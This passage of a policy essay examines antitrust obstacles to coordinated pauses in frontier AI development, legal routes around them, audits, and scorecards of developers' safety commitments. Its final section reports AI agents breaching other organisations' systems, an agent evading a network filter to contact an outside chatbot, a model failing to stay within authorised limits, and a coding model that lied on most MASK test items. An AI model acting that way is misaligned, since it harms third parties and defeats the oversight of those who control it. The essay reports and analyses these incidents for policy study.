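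Alaga and Schuett do not define how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or how similar two models must be for a failure in one to stop work on the other. If the triggers are vague, a market leader could exaggerate a failure to hold back its competitors, and a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. They recommend open testing and whistleblower protection, since a false alarm would probably require several teams to cooperate. A court would also have reason to examine the triggers closely, because companies could use a dishonest pause to protect their market positions.

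The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who checks compliance and how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Felstead's legal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | Considerable risk under the per se rule |
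| Common auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Still resembles a joint limit on output, but has a plausible argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | No violation if developers pause because the law requires it |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start and the least reliable. Developers would publish their test results before releasing a model, and outside researchers could then press them to pause. Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version because public attention fades and a single company that ignores the pressure could still cause severe harm. They consider a common auditor the most promising compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, and they think governments should eventually require pausing by law.

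### Whether a stronger pause is always riskier

Felstead claims that the features that make a pause work also help to prove an illegal agreement. This fits the step from voluntary pausing to a pausing agreement, which adds notification, monitoring and penalties. It fits less well for a common auditor or a legal requirement. A common auditor would probably check compliance better than competitors could, yet it carries less legal risk than a contract among them. A legal requirement should produce the highest compliance, and companies do not break antitrust law by obeying it.

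Making a pause more effective therefore increases the legal risk mainly when developers do so through promises to one another. Better evidence from an auditor or an order from a government can also make a pause more effective, without raising that risk as much.

Using an auditor does not entirely remove the antitrust risk. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could each sign a separate contract with a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum. They imagine that this would avoid antitrust trouble, but say they are not experts in the subject. The Texas cinema case casts doubt on this, because the Court found a conspiracy among distributors who had all dealt with the same cinema chain. Separate contracts that require every developer to stop when any one of them fails a test have the same basic structure.

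The best legal argument for an auditor depends on limiting its discretion, which may make it worse at keeping dangerous models off the market. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests, which leave no room for discretion, would help companies argue for the rule of reason. But Alaga and Schuett expect that whoever decides when work can resume will need discretion, because the evidence about a dangerous model will be uncertain.

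Their own advice on avoiding antitrust trouble supports Felstead's claim more directly, because nearly every precaution takes something away from the scheme.

| Precaution | What the scheme loses |
|---|---|
| Each developer commits to pause without discussing it with the others | A common trigger and start date |
| A developer reports a dangerous ability without mentioning any plan to pause | Assurance that the developer has stopped |
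| Developers share no commercially sensitive information | Some of the evidence needed to check compliance |
| Developers do not retaliate against companies that stay out | Pressure on outsiders to join |

The ban on retaliation may restrict developers less than it seems, because a developer can still race in response to a rival. But it should avoid joining with others to punish a company that refuses to take part, for example by denying it services.

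Contractual penalties would let developers punish a violation without starting a race. In the running example, a developer gains 0.7 in a period when it breaks the norm alone. If it has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 1.4 to remove that gain, which is more than half of what a period of mutual restraint is worth. Alaga and Schuett warn that a company might simply pay the penalty, and they suggest tying penalties to revenue. The penalty is also enforceable only if the contract is lawful. European law nullifies agreements that violate Article 101, so a developer that broke an unlawful pause could refuse to pay.

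Developers may not need such a contract if they have good evidence about one another. An auditor that published its findings could provide the small chance of discovery that deters patient developers in the running example, without anyone having to promise a pause. But if a violator is likely to gain a permanent lead quickly, a threat to race may come too late even with a good auditor, and developers would have more reason to want a binding pause.

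A cautious design would have the auditor publish each result and let each developer follow its own policy on how to respond. Alarming results could still lead several developers to pause at about the same time. This arrangement is legally safest if the developers set their policies independently. If they all adopted the same clause within a few weeks, promising to pause whenever the auditor reported a failure at any of them, a plaintiff could argue that the policies together amounted to an agreement to pause.

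## Exemptions, official guidance and legal mandates

Developers whose separate policies rely on the same auditor still run some legal risk, and developers that sign a firm agreement to pause run much more. To lower that risk, antitrust officials can say in advance what they will not challenge, Congress can change the law that judges apply, and a legislature can order every developer to take the same precautions.

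### Immunity and promises not to sue

Statutory immunity requires courts to reject any claim the statute covers, whoever brings it. A promise from the Justice Department or the FTC is much weaker because it only describes how those agencies intend to use their own discretion and does not bind customers or state attorneys general. The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* reports that states have publicly disagreed with federal enforcers over several recent mergers or acted without them. A promise can still help in a private suit, since courts may treat agency guidance as persuasive, according to Mondaq.

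Informal government approval gives no antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their programme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court answered that this would not have protected them. For the same reason, companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord could not use it to defend a later agreement to slow down development.

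| Route | Federal agencies | States and private plaintiffs | Could it cover an agreed pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue | Free to sue | Only if the Department accepted that pause |
| New collaboration guidelines | Both agencies explain what they will challenge | Free to sue | Unlikely |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Both agencies treat technical threat sharing as low risk | Free to sue | No |
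| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Must argue under the rule of reason | The same, and damages are not trebled | No, because it excludes limits on output |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Companies have a defence | Companies have a defence | Possibly, if the president starts the process |
| New statute | As Congress decides | As Congress decides | Yes, if Congress says so |

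### Review letters and guidelines

Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Developers could therefore submit a draft contract with a common auditor before signing it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* describes a 2020 letter about Avanci, a platform through which patent owners jointly license 5G technology. The Department thought the platform unlikely to harm competition, partly because each owner could still license its patents separately. Developers could ask for similar treatment of shared tests if each stayed free to decide when to release its models. A binding pause would be harder to defend on this reasoning because it is meant to remove that freedom.

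A letter also depends on who runs the Department, because a new antitrust head could take a different view of the same plan. The antitrust division's head left in February 2026, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post in July, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Guidelines apply to everyone, but agencies can reverse them just as easily. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, with a safe harbour for groups that held no more than 20 percent of any affected market. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the withdrawal and now chairs the FTC, later said that it had left millions of businesses without guidance.

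The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, and comments closed in May. In July, AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* noted that no replacement had appeared, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as still in progress. In mid-November, antitrust experts whom the Chamber consulted were still calling for guidance on AI safety.

Bringing back the old guidelines would do little for frontier developers. The largest would almost certainly exceed the safe harbour's limit of 20 percent of the market for frontier models, and the safe harbour never covered agreements that are illegal per se. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes a higher limit of 25 percent for joint research, which has the same drawback. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, instead proposes a safe harbour defined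 by its subject, AI safety and security, which could include the largest developers.

The 2014 statement on cybersecurity remained in effect after the withdrawal. It reassured companies that they could share technical details of attacks, such as malware signatures, without much antitrust risk. The Competitive Enterprise Institute considers it too narrow for AI, because developers also need to warn each other about jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data. An updated statement could address those warnings, but Mondaq points out that the existing one does not resolve whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or release timing.

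### What Congress has already protected

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects joint research in private lawsuits. If developers had notified the government of a joint safety-testing venture, customers who sued over it could recover only their actual loss instead of treble damages, and they would have to win under the rule of reason. According to Felstead, the Act's definition of a joint venture is broad enough to cover well-drafted safety collaborations, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

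He suggests that Congress amend the Act to permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk. The process would be transparent, temporary and open to review, and only specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would trigger it. The amendment would exempt a pause from the per se rule, but courts might still find the pause unlawful. Under the Act, judges must weigh factors that affect competition, and the Supreme Court refused in the engineers' case to count public safety as a reason for less competition. The amendment would therefore also have to make safety a factor that judges weigh.

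The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information for security purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act's wording already covers AI safety research, but he recommends an express exemption. The Act also expires unless Congress renews it, so companies that rely on it depend on renewals.

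The existing law that comes closest to permitting a coordinated pause is section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Congress exempted this section from the expiry date that applies to most of the Act, so it stays in force whether or not Congress renews the rest. It works as follows:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds a threat to national defence or preparedness and asks companies to help.
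2. The companies draft a voluntary agreement under government supervision.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. A company that keeps to the approved terms has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including claims under similar state laws.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, whereas a pause would hold a product back, so the attorney general's finding would be harder to justify. Developers also cannot start the process themselves, but if a president did, they could agree on a limit with much better protection than a review letter offers.

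### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, interprets this as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that Amodei's essay also considers coordinated limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver that covered only conversations might not protect any limits agreed in them.

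Ferguson responded on 15 September, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that what alarmed him was companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. The regulation would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. Two former officials thought an exemption unnecessary:

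- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products."
- Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, who was then running that division, offered instead to meet with anyone from a frontier developer who had a concern, but said nobody had asked for a meeting. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

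Supporters of clearer rules answer that uncertainty stops companies from cooperating even where they would win in court. The evidence for this is limited. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a better example, a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models. The three companies were already cooperating, so a lack of interest cannot explain their caution.

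OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk. His statement weakens the claim that antitrust law prevents such talks, but it does not show that the companies could lawfully agree on limits. *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed three days after his statement, showed that customers may sue even when federal officials are unconcerned.

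Both camps say they want to keep cartels illegal. Felstead does not ask for a general exemption, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute endorses a proposal that would not protect companies that agree on prices or output, or that share sensitive information the collaboration does not require. The institute also hopes that voluntary cooperation will reduce the need for regulation, so Ferguson's complaint about companies that want both does not apply to its proposal. But because the proposal excludes agreements on output, it would not protect a coordinated pause.

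Opponents of the exemption would also allow some safety talks. Hanley and Rao reject it but offer their own way to structure such talks. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend it more easily as technology changes, but this also means companies can rely on it less.

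For threat warnings and shared tests, the opponents have the better case. Existing law leaves room for both, and developers could ask Woodward's division for a letter before asking Congress for a new law. That argument does not apply to a joint limit on development. Kanter's assurance covers legitimate safety work, and Mondaq expects a coordinated slowdown to raise greater concerns. Khan's reliance on existing laws is also less convincing for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what a company could pay. If a joint limit is needed, somebody has to authorise it, and there seems little reason for competitors to set it when a government could.

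### Why a legal duty avoids the agreement problem

If a law requires every developer to test its models before release, a plaintiff cannot infer a conspiracy from the fact that they all do so, because each is obeying the law. Developers may also campaign for such a law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit companies from jointly lobbying for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. That protection does not extend to a private agreement to slow development while the companies wait for the law to pass.

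The legislature must also set the duty itself. If a state instead told developers to agree on a limit among themselves, their agreement would again raise an antitrust problem, and the companies would generally have to show that the state had clearly authorised and actively supervised it.

A law can also fund inspections through a compulsory levy. When inspections are voluntary, each developer would rather let its rivals pay for them. Suppose that inspections cost each developer 0.3 per period in the running example. Each developer gets 2.2 with inspections and restraint, compared with 1.0 in a race, but a developer that did not pay would get 2.5 as long as the others kept paying. A levy removes that option and gives inspectors a budget that no developer can withdraw after an unfavourable report.

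### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Even a weak annual audit could deter a patient developer, since a 5 percent chance of discovery per period is enough in the running example.

That figure assumes that rivals learn of a violation while they can still respond. The table shows the chance that the report arrives in time if a violation starts at a random point between annual audits, the audit always finds it, and the auditor takes two months to report it. The response windows come from Gan's model of two countries, so the figures are only illustrative for companies.

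| Months since the pause began | Response window | Chance that the report arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 83% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 55% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 31% |

A developer that knows its audit dates can delay detection longer by cheating just after an audit than by starting at a random time. Rivals would then learn of it 14 months later, which is too late in every row of the table. Quarterly audits would cut the longest delay to five months, which is short enough for all three windows. Surprise inspections or embedded evaluators could shorten it further.

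A late audit still has some value because the state can punish a violation even when rivals can no longer retaliate, but the fine must be large. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent lead is worth 7 more than mutual restraint. A fine collected one period later would have to be about 7.8 to offset that gain, roughly what a developer earns in three periods of mutual restraint. California's frontier AI law limits penalties to $1 million per violation, while Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value when it went public at about $1.5 trillion.

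An audit's findings also depend on the standard it uses. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework can pass more easily than one with a strict framework. A common minimum standard would prevent this and make results comparable. Having the state collect the fees and assign the auditors would also free auditors from pressure to please the companies they inspect.

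The bigger weakness may be that the audits do not begin until 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that in as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast. But if he is even roughly right, the audits will start too late to address that danger.

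### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. These laws give rivals more information to compare and make it riskier for a company to ignore its own promises.

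The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers are stronger than a duty to publish, but they mainly apply to models on the European market and may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

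None of these laws limits the pace of AI development, but Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 would. Hot Air, which is hostile to the proposals, reports that developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training as well as release if it found the risk unacceptable, subject to a defined procedure. Amodei also wants a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. These rules would cover the hidden internal progress that undermines a voluntary norm, but they would give officials far more power over private research.

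### Capture by established companies

Companies can also use regulation against their competitors. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic's acceptance of embedded evaluators becomes a competitive advantage only if the state imposes the same burden on everyone else. It cites "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase for rules supported by both moral reformers and people who profit from them.

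This is a real danger, but Amodei's support for a common rule is poor evidence of his motives. Such a rule would be requested both by a company that wanted to exclude competitors and by one that sincerely feared a race but could not slow down alone without falling behind. He has also been consistent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that he recommended testing and auditing to the Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. A rule's details are a better guide to that danger than its supporters' motives.

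Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. California reduces this problem by applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a well-funded newcomer could train a very dangerous model before it earned that much. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover such a newcomer, but it would also burden some small companies.

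Control over the tests is another concern. AI Central observes that a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it. The American Conservative similarly claims that METR, an evaluator, receives some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's findings may be sound, but Anthropic's rivals would have reason to object if the law made METR the only licensed evaluator. A regulator could license several evaluators, publish their funding and decide which one inspects each company.

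### Rivals outside the jurisdiction

A national law can bind foreign developers that sell in the country, but it has little power over those that do not. In the earlier two-firm example, a newcomer at full speed caught up in two years with leaders that were limiting their speed. If a shortage of chips or customers held the newcomer to 70 percent of full speed, it would need five years. Restricting its access to chips could therefore let a domestic speed limit last longer, but not indefinitely.

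An American antitrust exemption would not bind the European Commission, which could still use Article 101 to investigate a pause that affected European customers. A duty that applied to each developer separately would be harder to challenge, because Article 101 requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

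## How AI developers have kept their safety commitments

The laws now in force mostly require developers to publish safety policies and follow them, so developers still decide what to promise. Their rivals have to judge from past conduct how far to trust those promises. Since 2023, researchers have scored developers on many of these promises, and competition has tested the one that is most expensive to keep, the promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

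### Three scorecards

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

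The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Some commitments, such as protecting model weights, hardly apply to companies that develop few models of their own, so the gap does not show that membership makes a company more careful.

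A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks, not whether the companies had kept them. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a firm promise more credit than a phrase like "may consider". The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. Older industries have had decades to develop their standards, which partly explains the low scores. But a framework that combined the 12 companies' best provision on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could score much higher by copying their peers.

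The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers companies' conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, and xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

| | 2023 commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index |
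|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Public evidence that a company kept its commitments | What a company promises | Experts' judgement of a company's practices |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three scorecards, although the scorecards use different methods. The order of Meta and Google DeepMind is less certain. Meta is slightly ahead on frameworks because it makes more explicit promises, but Stelling and colleagues note that another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5 percent.

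The scorers also have their own interests. Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 percent. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI development, and two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much they disagreed.

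### Why missing evidence does not prove a breach

Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit for an indicator unless they found adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them if it published nothing about what it had done.

A company can keep a promise and still score zero because it published no evidence. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies keep a promise, that half of those 80 publish evidence, and that none of the 20 violators does. Sixty companies then score zero, although 40 of them kept the promise. A rival that treated every zero as a violation would be wrong two times out of three, and if it responded by racing, it would mostly punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

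Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero and the average was 17 percent. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure in the abstract.) Companies sometimes have a good reason to stay silent, because describing their defences in detail would help thieves get past them. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is possible. Anthropic, for instance, states that it has a programme for detecting insider threats but does not explain how it works.

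A high score does not prove compliance either. Wang and colleagues credited companies for helpful steps even if they also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that generate neither passed automatically. The eight companies that generate audio or images averaged 84 percent.

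Even good evidence that a company kept a promise would not show that the promise changed what the company did, since it might have taken the same steps anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, describing what they did to meet each one.

### Commitments that help the company

If companies keep promises mainly when doing so benefits them, they should score better on commitments that also serve their business. In the table below, the counts come from Wang and colleagues, and the last column is an interpretation.

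| Commitment | Companies with public evidence | Likely effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 of 16 | Advertises the product |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Requires little effort |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 | May shift blame to users who ignore the warning |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Brings useful warnings but may expose secrets |
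| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Exposes the company to scrutiny |
| Test for every risk on the White House's list | 2 of 16 | Takes time and expert staff |
| Give safety teams resources or authority | 2 of 16 | May delay a launch |

Most of the table fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces. All 16 companies met the forum criterion because they had joined the same government consortium, whether or not they shared any information about risks with it.

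Other results fit this pattern less well. Half the companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, although such programmes cost little and work better when more people know about them. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which would cost far less than delaying a product. Weight security is an even clearer exception, because it had the lowest score although model weights are among a developer's most valuable possessions and protecting them is good for business as well as safety. Companies probably score badly here because disclosing their security measures is risky, and the same may be true of disclosing their contacts with the government. The table is therefore better evidence of which commitments companies publicise than of which ones they keep.

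The frameworks show a similar split in what companies are willing to promise. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model, a promise that leaves the decision with the company. All 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, which would let those evaluators publish embarrassing findings.

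### The promise to stop

Stopping development is a greater sacrifice for a company than any item in the table. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Labs ignored the call, but they broke no commitment because none of them had promised to pause. Four months later, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted the White House commitments, which did not mention stopping development or limit how fast the companies could train systems.

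Over the next two years, developers made stronger promises in their own frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 published policies set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger. Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Each company would judge for itself whether its models had reached these thresholds.

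OpenAI made its safety commitments depend partly on its rivals' conduct. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, and it would announce any adjustment publicly. The adjustment could not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards would have to remain more protective than the rival's.

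The clause resembles the threats that sustain cooperation in a repeated game. A rival that benefits from OpenAI's caution has a reason not to trigger it, and a public release is much easier to detect than a secret training run. But a single careless developer is enough to trigger it. If each of three rivals independently has a 20 percent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will. If the other developers had similar clauses, they could then lower their safeguards too. The last condition would require each developer to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, but they could still fall most of the way to that level.

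OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because withholding a dangerous ability protects the public less when a careless competitor already offers it. The argument is strongest for misuse, since a criminal needs only one source. It is weaker for accidents and loss of control, because a second poorly guarded system adds its own danger.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's earlier promise had a similar exception. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required it to pause if a model became dangerous before the necessary safeguards were ready. However, under a footnote in version 2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the requirement to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid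 slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company with a long lead has time to wait, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan. But if every developer paused only when it had a significant lead, and none was more than a few months ahead, none would have to pause.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes two reasons people at Anthropic gave for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

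Karnofsky's reason matters for the design of any commitment to stop. If a bad test result means an expensive halt, the people who run and interpret the test have an incentive to find the model safe, so a stricter promise can produce less reliable evidence. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem because it would not lose money if the company stopped.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks violations of corporate AI safety policies. She argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for large training runs expect a return.

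The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made a pause conditional on their competitors. The experts on its panel called this a "moving goalpost". A company may have a good reason to change its policy, such as learning that a threshold was badly chosen. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly tell such a change from a retreat unless companies publish a record of their changes with reasons.

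Openly removing a promise also differs from breaking it, because rivals that knew about the change could stop relying on the pledge. Anthropic did not become less cautious at once. By Amodei's account, it held back its model Mythos from that month until June, when it released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. The presence or absence of a written promise therefore seems a poor guide to how cautiously a developer will act, at least when the developer can rewrite the promise at will.

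### Disputed breaches

Some companies have been accused, more seriously, of ignoring a promise still in force. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) for a model with this classification, and that OpenAI did not have them in place. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

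OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The blogger thezvi and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, both found the text unambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed. Even if that reading was right, the safeguards depended on an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test.

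A second accusation is that xAI broke its own limit on dishonest models. In August 2025, it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. She thinks the danger is arguably greater in such models because they carry out tasks on their own. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

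The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, but anyone can check its comparison of 71.9 with 50. Vague promises are much harder to check, so a company can protect itself from accusations by making its promises less precise. California's law may add to this incentive because it lets the state fine a developer for violating its own framework. Gallagher describes Anthropic's frontier compliance framework, published shortly before that law took effect, as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy.

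### The pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless stopped some important work in 2026, though not all of it voluntarily. In June, within days of the public release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. The table lists voluntary halts between August and October, before Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining.

| Company | Apparent trigger | What stopped | Length | What rivals did meanwhile |
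|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic halted some work of its own; DeepSeek released a test model |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | OpenAI halted some training |
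| Meta, by mid-September | Concerns about safety and security | The launch of a Muse model | Unclear | OpenAI and Anthropic released new models early that month |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Most other work with its most capable models | Until it had further safeguards | Anthropic and Google announced new models |
| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | The model's public release | Indefinite | The same |

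OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August halts. The September halt was the broadest. OpenAI wrote that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use", so its most capable models would also stop work that involved outside tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the September halt to the chatbot incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

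Each company appears to have halted for internal reasons. No halt depended on a rival stopping too, and none was prompted by a failure at a rival, which is what would trigger a pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, without waiting for promises from its competitors.

Liability and security are enough to explain most of this. If a company's agents break into another company's computers, there is an identifiable victim who can sue, and the company can expect attention from the authorities. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In the running example, a developer loses 0.4 if it restrains itself for one period while its rival races. If carrying on has a 10 percent chance of causing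 another incident, the developer does better to stop, even if its rival races, when it would lose more than 4 from an incident. Harm to other people affects this decision only if they or the authorities can make the developer pay for it.

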